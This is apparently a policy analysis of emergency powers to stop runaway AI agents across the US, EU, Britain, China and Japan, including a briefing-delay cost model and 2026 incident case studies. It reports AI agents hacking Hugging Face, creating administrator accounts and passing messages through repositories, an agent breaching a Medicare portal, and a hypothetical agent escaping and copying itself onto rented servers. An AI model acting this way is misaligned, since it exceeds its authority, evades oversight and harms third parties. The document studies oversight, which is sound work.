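The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a mandatory testing program at the Department of Energy. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. Legislators could draw on the plan when writing later laws, but they would not learn from it about an emergency in progress.

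Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A slow legislature would therefore prolong the pause, whereas under most emergency laws it lets a danger continue. The ban would not by itself shut down a system that had already escaped.

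Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewable every 10 years, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Waiting for Congress to approve a shutdown would be impractical in an emergency, but the wait is much less of a problem for a charter that lasts a decade.

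The ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill, would set up a board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to investigate major cyber incidents after they happen, including attacks that involve AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open a case, would answer to regular congressional oversight and would have no enforcement power. A slow vote would matter less here than during an emergency, because the board's job is to find causes and suggest ways to prevent a repeat.

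### What state legislatures hear

Several states have passed laws while Congress debates. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of a developer's safeguards, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the audits don't begin until 2028.

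In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incidents, much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. It can also choose to pass individual reports to the legislature, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. A California legislator may therefore learn of a particular incident within days, or only as part of a total.

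Texas's Artificial Intelligence Council can issue reports to the legislature but cannot make binding rules or override a state agency. If a Texas agency needed legislative approval before acting, it might wait well over a year without a special session, because the legislature meets in regular session only every other year.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois work mainly through published plans, incident reports and audits. These can alert an official to a dangerous model, and penalties give companies a reason to comply. But neither California's emergency office nor the Texas council can issue an emergency order like the one in section 8. A state official who received an alarming incident report would probably have to rely on the developer's cooperation, a court or the federal government.

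The FRONTIER Act as introduced would narrow the state role further. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. State attorneys general, but not state legislatures, could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal government. The California legislature could therefore lose the information behind its yearly report soon after it receives the first one.

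### What is in force, and what happens in January

The main federal AI security measure in force in December 2026 is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. If government testers found something alarming, they could warn the developer, but the framework would give them no power to block the release.

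Neither emergency bill had become law by the start of December. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass his bill before the session ended. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

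The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, under Democratic control (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Bills that have not passed by then die with the old Congress. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, even word for word, but the bills get new numbers and start over in committee.

Trahan has already begun rewriting her bill. An outline she released on November 19 would keep stricter state laws in place and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help his bill get a hearing. Both bills would still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

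If both bills come back unchanged, Congress will have to decide which department is in charge. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause cancels any other federal power to restrict a developer's model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the other law expressly refers to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If an agent escaped while both laws were in force, Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to an incident that had already occurred, and the developer's lawyers could argue that only Commerce had the power to stop the agent.

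## What the European Union, Britain, China and Japan require

The European Union has an AI law that lets officials take a dangerous model off the market. Officials must inform or consult member states' governments before taking some steps, but the law never requires them to tell the European Parliament about a particular case. Britain, China and Japan would mostly have to use laws written for other dangers, such as floods, epidemics and cyberattacks.

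### An alert from the scientific panel

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. National authorities enforce part of it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rest, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents, through its AI Office. An amending law in July 2026 gave the office new powers to investigate and put it in charge of AI systems within very large online platforms, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

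The EU's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, can give the AI Office early warnings. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level." The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company that provides the model.

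The Commission's rules for the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require a majority of members to agree to an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, which could take a while to collect at a weekend or during the summer holidays. The panel can also vote by silence procedure, which in EU practice means that a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. That would be much faster if the deadline is short.

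The AI Office then has up to two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The process could take longer, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete and the office can ask for more information before it decides. But the office does not have to use the full two weeks, and in an emergency it could decide within the hour.

Before the office can act on the alert, the Commission must inform the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. This is like a prior briefing to legislators, except that it goes to governments. Article 90 doesn't require a meeting, a reply or a minimum wait, so an email to the 27 representatives would probably be enough. In the hypothetical case, an official could send it at 1 a.m. and demand documents from the developer a few minutes later.

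The duty to inform the Board before acting seems to apply only when the panel has issued a qualified alert under Article 90. If the AI Office learns of the same danger from the developer, the only duty in the article that could apply is to inform the Board of "any measure," with no deadline. An alert from the panel therefore adds a small step that the office could otherwise leave until later.

Developers' incident reports are likely to take more time than the email. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), compares Chinese rules with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

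### Testing a model and taking it off the market

The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market. One, under Article 91, is to demand documents and information. Another, under Article 92, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, but only "after consulting the Board."

Consulting takes longer than informing because the representatives need a chance to answer. The Act sets no deadline for their answers and no minimum time for them to reply. The office could ask for replies by the next morning, but a provider that disliked the evaluation might later argue that the office hadn't really consulted anyone. A careful official may therefore allow a day or two, even though the Board can't veto the evaluation.

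The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it during an evaluation. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which is useful if the provider might tune the model to pass. But a full evaluation would probably take too long if an agent were already copying itself.

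Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a danger from its model, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so the request is close to an order.

On paper, the Commission can order a recall more easily than it can demand safety improvements. It can require measures to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern," but the clause on restricting and recalling models doesn't mention an evaluation. In a hurry, the Commission could perhaps restrict or recall a model without an evaluation, and so without having to consult the Board. The provider might object that a recall without any testing doesn't meet the article's requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate."

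These powers have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice," with the formal powers in reserve. Starting with discussions makes sense when a safety document is missing. But in an emergency, an office used to talking first could easily lose more time in discussions with the developer than in writing to the Board.

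### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the July 2026 rules also lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures against a provider "on grounds of urgency" if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The rules came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

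The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings against the provider. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but this doesn't delay an urgent order. Article 5(3) doesn't require the Commission to inform or consult the Board. It is unclear whether Article 90's general duty to report measures to the Board applies, because that duty covers measures under the AI Act and the interim power comes from a separate regulation.

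The Commission can issue an interim order only if there is danger and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an escaped agent would often be some evidence that the developer had failed to do so. But a developer might take every precaution the Act requires and still lose control of its model, in which case officials would face an emergency without an obvious infringement.

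A provider could also challenge the Commission's right to give itself this power. The Commission based the July rules on two articles of the AI Act, one about how to run evaluations and the other about how to run proceedings that lead to fines. Neither plainly covers an urgent ban on a model. The challenge might fail, and going to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend an order, so it would not necessarily delay the emergency response. But the prospect of a challenge could still make the Commission's lawyers nervous about signing an order.

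Like the two American bills, the EU rules for general-purpose models bind the company that provides the model, so they wouldn't stop the copies in the hypothetical case. To stop them, the Commission would need the hosting company's cooperation or help from a national authority with power over the servers.

### Changing the rules takes three months

The European Parliament gets a real chance to stop the Commission only when the Commission changes the AI Act's rules. The Act lets it update certain details through delegated acts, which are regulations that the Commission adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council have lent to it. (The Council, where member states' ministers meet, is the EU's other legislative chamber.)

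The Commission must notify both chambers as soon as it adopts a delegated act. Under Article 97, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, the act enters into force only if neither chamber objects within three months. Either chamber can extend the period by three months. The wait ends early if both tell the Commission they won't object. This resembles the 60-day wait in the Congressional Review Act, except that either chamber can block the act alone, much like the one-house veto that Congress lost in Chadha's case.

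Suppose researchers find that a new training method makes much smaller models dangerous. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the Commission can lower this threshold by delegated act. If it notified the European Parliament and the Council on September 1, the new threshold could not apply before December unless both agreed sooner, and an extension would delay it until March. Until then, the smaller models would stay outside the strictest rules.

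If the Commission is worried about one model, it can designate that model as posing systemic risk without a delegated act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. The three-month wait therefore delays changes that affect every developer, but not action against a single company.

Some other EU laws waive the waiting period in an emergency. The food labelling regulation, for example, lets an urgent delegated act apply at once and stay in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 of the AI Act has no such procedure. This seems like an oversight, although the power to act against individual models makes it less serious.

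Parliament and the Council can also revoke the delegated powers at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date set in the decision, but existing delegated acts stay in force. Revocation would therefore do little to help legislators undo a rule they have already let through.

The Commission created the interim power, which allows a model to be banned overnight, through a different procedure. It used an implementing regulation, a type of act that a committee of member-state representatives reviews. Parliament can object that a draft goes beyond what the law allows. The Commission must then reconsider the draft but may still adopt it. The Commission published the rules on July 21, 2026, and they took effect 20 days later, a shorter wait than for a change to a computing threshold.

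### What the European Parliament receives

Parliament otherwise hears about AI enforcement mostly through periodic reports. *Article 112*, as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, required the Commission to assess every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* is an example.

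By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must complete a general review by August 2029, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, and assess the Act's enforcement by August 2031. The article doesn't require any of these reports to list individual alerts or orders. If the Commission took a model off the market in September 2026, it could wait almost two years before it had to give Parliament a report likely to discuss the episode.

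Members of Parliament can ask sooner. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer their questions, and Parliament's rules give it three weeks for an urgent written question and six for an ordinary one. But members have to know there is something to ask about, and while a recall would make the news, an expert alert that the AI Office quietly closed might not.

National parliaments may find it easier to learn what the AI Board has heard, because their ministers are responsible for the officials who sit on it. A member of the Danish or Irish parliament, for example, could ask the minister. The AI Act doesn't require governments to volunteer the information, and much of it would be confidential.

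### British regulations that lapse within a week

Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. In the hypothetical case, a British minister would probably have to consider the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, Part 2 of which lets the government make emergency regulations. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes this power as a last resort. A UK parliamentary committee noted that the government didn't use it for its Covid-19 laws.

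The regulations can contain almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, so they could bind the hosting company as well as the developer. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone, and nobody has to inform Parliament first.

Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the minister must begin the regulations with a statement that describes the emergency and declares, among other things, that the legal conditions are met, that the effect of the regulations is proportionate to the emergency, and that they respect human rights. Lawyers could prepare a template for an AI incident in advance, but someone would still have to check that each declaration was true.

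Parliament considers the regulations after they are made. Under section 27, in *Part 2 Emergency powers*, a minister must lay them before Parliament "as soon as is reasonably practicable." They lapse at the end of seven days, counting from the day of laying, unless each House votes to approve them. The two Houses can also end them sooner by passing resolutions against them.

The Act deals with the August recess too. If Parliament isn't due to meet within five days of the regulations, counting the day the minister makes them, section 28 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires it to meet within that time. Suppose the minister makes the regulations at 1:15 on Saturday morning. Parliament would have to meet by Wednesday. If the minister laid the regulations that day and the Houses didn't approve them, they would lapse at the end of the following Tuesday. They would have been in force for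 11 days:

$$5 + 7 - 1 = 11$$

The subtraction avoids counting Wednesday twice. Eleven days would be more than enough to shut down the copies, and the minister wouldn't need anybody's permission until those days were nearly over. Even with approval, the regulations lapse after 30 days, though the government can make new ones.

Unlike the American bills, which put the burden on the legislature, the British rule requires the government to win two votes to keep its measure. It also protects against legislators who never read the papers, because the emergency regulations end if they do nothing. But the regulations could lapse while an agent is still at large if Parliament is too divided or distracted to vote within a week.

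While the law was still a bill, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004), to send the regulations to an Emergency Powers Committee of Privy Counsellors before they took effect. Privy Counsellors are mostly senior politicians, and their oath lets the government share secrets with them. The committee would have reflected the balance of parties in the House of Commons and provided "an initial parliamentary check." The Act as passed doesn't include the committee. A standing committee would have been quicker to consult than the two Houses, but the minister in the hypothetical case would still have spent part of the night telephoning its members.

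### Would a runaway agent count as an emergency in Britain?

These powers require an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security, and the threat must affect at least a whole region. Under the Act, damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, damage to property, and disruption to communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food, water or energy. Threats to security count only if they come from war or terrorism, and an AI agent acting on no one's behalf fits neither category very well.

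An agent that was shutting down hospital computers across the north of England would easily qualify. The agent in the hypothetical case has so far only copied itself and rented servers. Loss of control isn't on the list, so the minister would have to argue that the agent might soon cause one of the listed harms and that the harm would be serious.

The minister can act before any damage is done, because the Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur." But the need must also be urgent, and the minister must think that relying on existing laws would risk serious delay. An expert finding that the agent had already probed the power grid would make the decision far easier than a finding that it had only escaped. Much of the delay in Britain might therefore come from deciding whether the Act applied.

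The experts would probably come from the AI Security Institute, the part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests advanced models. The institute has no statute of its own and relies on developers for access to their models. It can't order a company to suspend a model. It can warn ministers, but no law requires it to brief Parliament before or after doing so. Members of Parliament who want to know what it found can question the minister or call officials before a committee.

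The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would partly fill the gap between a warning and emergency regulations. It would let the Secretary of State direct companies covered by Britain's cybersecurity rules to take specific steps to protect national security. The rules already cover cloud computing services, and the bill would add large data centres. If the copies threatened national security, the minister could then give the hosting company an order without declaring a national emergency. A small hosting company might be too small for the rules to cover, however, and an agent looking for cheap servers could well end up using one.

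### China files its emergency orders afterwards

Chinese leaders have spoken about AI emergencies more openly than most other leaders. In February 2025, the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for widespread monitoring and prevention. In April, President Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, according to Zhang and colleagues.

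Chinese officials get their emergency powers mainly from the Emergency Response Law, which was revised in 2024. Appearing on this list doesn't give any official a new power to shut down a model. Once an emergency begins, the law lets local governments restrict the use of equipment and facilities and halt business activities that might spread the harm. This wording predates today's AI agents but seems to cover a hosting company whose servers are running the copies.

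Chinese law lets governments act in an emergency before they report to the legislature. A government at county level or above must promptly file its emergency decisions, orders and measures with the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level, the smaller body that does the congress's work between its yearly sessions. When the emergency response is over, the government must also give the standing committee a special report on it.

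"Promptly" isn't defined in hours, and the standing committee doesn't have to approve anything. In the hypothetical case, a Chinese official could sign the order at 1:15 a.m. and leave the filing to staff. A standing committee can annul orders by the government at its own level, and the filing alerts it to an order it may want to annul. In practice the Communist Party directs both bodies, and an official is probably more worried about the Party's reaction than the committee's.

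In China, the legislature must act before a measure takes effect only in the most extreme cases. The constitution allows a state of emergency if ordinary emergency measures aren't enough. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must decide on one that covers the whole country or an entire province, while the State Council, China's cabinet, can decide on one for part of a province. A single runaway agent would hardly justify a state of emergency, though one that disabled a large power network might.

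China also has rules specifically for AI companies. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a violation. Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines from a national standards committee that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do before, during and after an incident. Zhang and colleagues also find that Chinese measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, so a hosting company would find more guidance on a tampered chatbot than on a model that had escaped.

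A government can't tell its legislature about an incident it never discovered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference (2026) published in November, examined 24 countries using public information from before September. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The writing group, led mostly by Chinese institutions, didn't rank the countries, and public documents may miss arrangements that governments keep secret. Still, the finding suggests that under a filing rule like China's, governments would often have nothing to file.

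### Japan asks a commission before it breaks in

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes the technology. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines and no power to shut down a model. An official dealing with a runaway agent would more likely use two laws passed the same month, known in Japan as the active cyber defence laws.

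These laws let the government look for signs of cyberattacks in communications data and disable the computers used in an attack. Specially designated police officers can order a computer's administrator to remove the danger, or break into the computer and remove it themselves. The armed forces can act similarly against especially sophisticated foreign attacks if the Prime Minister orders it. The powers take effect in stages, with full operation due in 2027.

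This approach suits the hypothetical case better than the American and EU rules because it targets the machine instead of the company that made the model. Japanese officers wouldn't need to establish who had built the agent before disabling a server that was attacking a hospital. They can also act against servers abroad after consulting the foreign ministry. But the laws cover cyberattacks that threaten serious harm, and an agent that has only copied itself may not have started one.

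Japan's police and armed forces normally need approval from an independent commission before they disable a computer. The Prime Minister appoints the commission's chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of the Diet, so legislators help choose who judges the measures but don't have to judge each one themselves.

In an emergency, officers who have no time to get approval may act first, but they must notify the commission promptly afterwards. A police officer who sees an agent attacking a hospital's network could disable the server at once. The commission can then review the action and recommend changes, although a later review would not make up for an hour lost waiting for approval, or restore a server that the police disabled by mistake.

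The commission reports to the Diet once a year and publishes a summary. Legislators amended the bill to specify what the report must cover, such as the number of requests the commission received and approved. A single operation against an AI agent may therefore appear only as part of a total. Members of the Diet could learn, for example, that the police had used the emergency exception nine times, but not whether any of those cases involved AI.

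Of the four, only Japan requires outside approval for each ordinary operation. The approval comes from a five-member oversight commission that can meet quickly, rather than from a parliament. As a result, elected politicians learn less, and later, than they would in Britain. An oversight commission can also become comfortable with the officials it sees every week, and a yearly report of totals is unlikely to show this.

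### The regimes side by side

The table lists who must be notified of a measure under each regime. It excludes what developers must report to governments. The American entry covers the two House bills, which aren't law.

| Regime | Who acts | Who must hear about it | Before or after | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, assessment after an expert alert | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Board | Before | None, though the office has two weeks to process the alert |
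| EU, evaluation of a model | AI Office | AI Board, which it must consult | Before | None |
| EU, recall of one model | Commission | AI Board | Before if it follows an expert alert, otherwise unclear | None |
| EU, urgent interim measure | Commission | Nobody named in the rule | Neither | None |
| EU, change to the rules by delegated act | Commission | Parliament and Council, either of which can block it | Before it takes effect | Three months, or six with an extension |
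| Britain, emergency regulations | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Both Houses of Parliament | After | As soon as reasonably practicable; the measure lapses seven days after laying unless both Houses approve |
| China, emergency orders | Governments at county level and above | Standing committee of the people's congress at the same level | After | Promptly, with a special report once the response ends |
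| Japan, disabling a computer | Police, or the armed forces on the Prime Minister's order | Independent commission, which must approve; the Diet receives a yearly report | Before, or after if there is no time | Prompt notice to the commission after an urgent measure |
| United States, two House bills | Secretary of Commerce or of Homeland Security | Congress | After, or "upon" the order | Three days under one bill, no number of days under the other |

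## How much time a briefing costs

Briefing a legislator takes an hour or two if the right person is awake and near a phone. That time matters more when the rest of the response is fast. In the AI incidents of 2026, companies and agencies mostly needed days or weeks to notice a problem and pass it on, so an hour with a committee chair would have added little to the delay. In the hypothetical case, everyone else works quickly, and waiting for the chair's plane to land would take most of the night.

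### From the alarm to the shutdown

The table lists the steps of a response in order. The time limits come from the two House bills and California's law.

| Step | Longest time the law allows | Does it delay the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No limit | Yes |
| Developer's report | 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act and, normally, in California; 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, unless officials hear from someone else |
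| Verification | 72 hours for an assessor's referral under the FRONTIER Act, otherwise no limit | Yes |
| Decision | No limit | Yes |
| Briefing legislators | Neither House bill requires a briefing before an order | Only if the law puts it first and it outlasts the drafting |
| Writing and serving the order | No limit | Yes |
| Compliance | Whatever the order says | No, but it delays the effect |
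| Notice to Congress | Three days after the order under the FRONTIER Act | No |

Suppose the developer and the assessor each take the full three days the FRONTIER Act allows, and the assessor learns of the danger only when the developer files its report. The Secretary of Commerce then receives the referral after six days. A two-hour briefing at that point would lengthen the response by just over 1%.

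The hypothetical case runs much faster, since the minister can sign a little over two hours after the alarm. If the minister has to wait for the chair to land just after 8 a.m., that becomes about nine hours, four times as long. A rule that requires a briefing first therefore does the most harm where the rest of the system already works well, and little harm where the government hears about most incidents a month late.

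The legal limits are maximums, so a developer can phone at once. But the reporting period can also start later than one would expect. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of rules for deciding which incidents to escalate to ten AI incidents, and compared those rules with existing law. It found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

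In the hypothetical case, no such harm has happened yet, so a Californian developer might have nothing to report at 11 p.m., and the 15 days for reporting would not have begun. The exception would be if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, which Gomez and colleagues identify as the one trigger in SB 53 that needs no proof of harm.

### When a briefing is worth the wait

A briefing can also prevent a mistake, because a legislator's question may expose a false alarm before the government shuts down a useful system. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, can illustrate how to weigh that benefit against the harm done while officials wait.

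Let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real, $c$ the share of false alarms that a briefing catches, $F$ the cost of a needless shutdown, and $\Delta H$ the extra harm that a real threat does during the wait. Briefing first pays if

$$(1-p)\,c\,F > p\,\Delta H.$$

The left side is the average loss avoided by catching false alarms in the briefing, and the right side is the average loss from being late when the danger is real.

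If officials think a threat is 70% likely to be real, a briefing catches 30% of false alarms, and a needless shutdown costs $200 million, the left side is $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 200 = 18$, or $18 million. Briefing first breaks even when $0.7\,\Delta H$ is also $18 million, so $\Delta H$ is about $25.7 million.

Suppose the harm stands at $1 million when the minister is ready to sign, and doubles every two hours. After a wait of $d$ hours it has reached $2^{d/2}$ million dollars, so the wait has added $2^{d/2} - 1$ million. Setting that equal to 25.7 gives

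$$d = 2\log_2(26.7) \approx 9.5 \text{ hours}.$$

On these numbers, the minister should wait for the committee chair, whose plane lands in seven hours, because the harm from a loose agent starts small and a needless shutdown is expensive. If the experts were surer of their finding, the minister should not wait.

| Chance that the threat is real | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.9 hours |
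| 70% | 9.5 hours |
| 90% | 5.9 hours |
| 99% | 1.4 hours |

At 90%, the minister should sign without waiting for the plane. The acceptable wait is also proportional to the doubling time, so if the harm doubled every hour instead of every two hours, the acceptable wait would fall from 9.5 hours to about 4.7.

Late detection also leaves less time for a briefing. If the engineer had noticed the agent eight hours later, the harm would have doubled four more times, to $16 million, before the minister could act. The longest acceptable wait would have fallen from 9.5 hours to about 2.8 hours.

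$c$ is the least certain number in the model. Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms legislators catch, and $c$ should cover only those that the experts, the lawyers and the company would all have missed. Members of a technology committee may know a lot about how a shutdown would affect hospitals in their districts, but they are unlikely to spot an error in the analysis of a server log at 1 a.m.

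In the model, legislators also never talk the minister out of a correct order. Suppose they do so in 5% of real cases, and that each such mistake lets the damage reach $1 billion. The average loss would be $0.7 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 35$ million dollars. That is more than the $18 million saved on false alarms, so briefing first would increase losses overall even if it took no time.

Most important, the model treats the $200 million as lost the moment the minister signs, but many shutdowns can be reversed. If the $200 million is the cost of a 20-day shutdown, each day costs $10 million. The minister could sign at once and brief legislators over the next 9.5 hours. If they exposed a false alarm at the end, the mistake would have cost about $4 million. Briefing them before signing would avoid that $4 million only in the 9% of cases where the alarm is false and the briefing catches it,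 so the average saving is about $360,000. The expected harm from the delay is $18 million.

Given these numbers, it is better to sign a reversible shutdown order first and brief afterwards, however short the briefing is. The case for briefing first is strongest for orders that can't easily be undone, such as one that makes a company delete a model or cuts off a system while it is controlling a power plant.

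### Three incidents with dates

Three incidents in 2026 have public records detailed enough to show roughly who knew what and when. Only the Anthropic case involved a government order to a developer.

| | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble began | July 11 | June 19, Australian time | Date of the warning not public |
| Developer knew | July 20 | By August 12 | Not public |
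| Government knew | By July 23 | Email arrived September 10, read September 11 | By June 12 |
| Government acted | No order | Took its own portal offline on September 15 | Ordered restrictions on June 12 |
| Legislators heard | July 21, from OpenAI's public statement | September 24, from the Prime Minister's press conference | No known notice; members were asking questions by June 18 |

### The attack on Hugging Face

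OpenAI had two chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, based on the timeline in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, and the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5 another alert led staff to an intruder's account with administrator rights in a shared software store. They took the store offline and closed some of the gaps, but the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

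Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the attackers only after a new alert on July 19 and a comparison of stolen passwords on July 20.

The government appears to have learned about the attack around the same time as everyone else. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21. Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed, but didn't say when (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). In August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any agency. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had named none in its reply.

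OpenAI may well have had no duty to tell anyone about the attack. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that no federal law requires companies to report on models they use only internally, and they think the attack fell below the thresholds in the state laws.

Members of Congress learned of the incident from the public statement and the press. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter. The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), takes its facts from news reports and OpenAI's web post. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on September 9 and gave the company until October 1 to answer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. On September 10 Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI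 to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' risks, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). He evidently thought the agencies still lacked that information more than seven weeks after the announcement.

A duty to brief Congress before acting would have made no difference here, because the attack had ended a week before anyone who could have stopped the agents understood what had happened. If OpenAI had raised the alarm on July 11, a briefing could have given the agents more time. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That averages almost 150 an hour over five full days. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 300 more actions during a two-hour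 briefing and about 1,000 during a seven-hour wait. Many of the actions were probably harmless failures, but the agents needed only a few to succeed.

The cleanup also gives some idea of how long compliance takes. Early on July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents used to pass messages. The company reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack by July 23. It then found another version, which it shut down on July 29. OpenAI wanted to stop these models and owned the systems they ran on, yet it needed nine days to finish. A reluctant company, or several hosting companies, could easily take longer to carry out an emergency order.

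### The Medicare portal

This is the best documented of the three cases because the Australian government gave parliament papers on it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out their contents day by day. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, some 54 days later, after searching through old training and test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

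The warning went by email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, and nobody read it until a routine check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The agency's security staff began testing whether the weakness was real on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it and took the portal offline at 6 p.m.

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI accounts for about 83 of those days and Services Australia for the other five or so. Five days still seems long for a warning about a hacked health website, though agency staff rated the impact as low.

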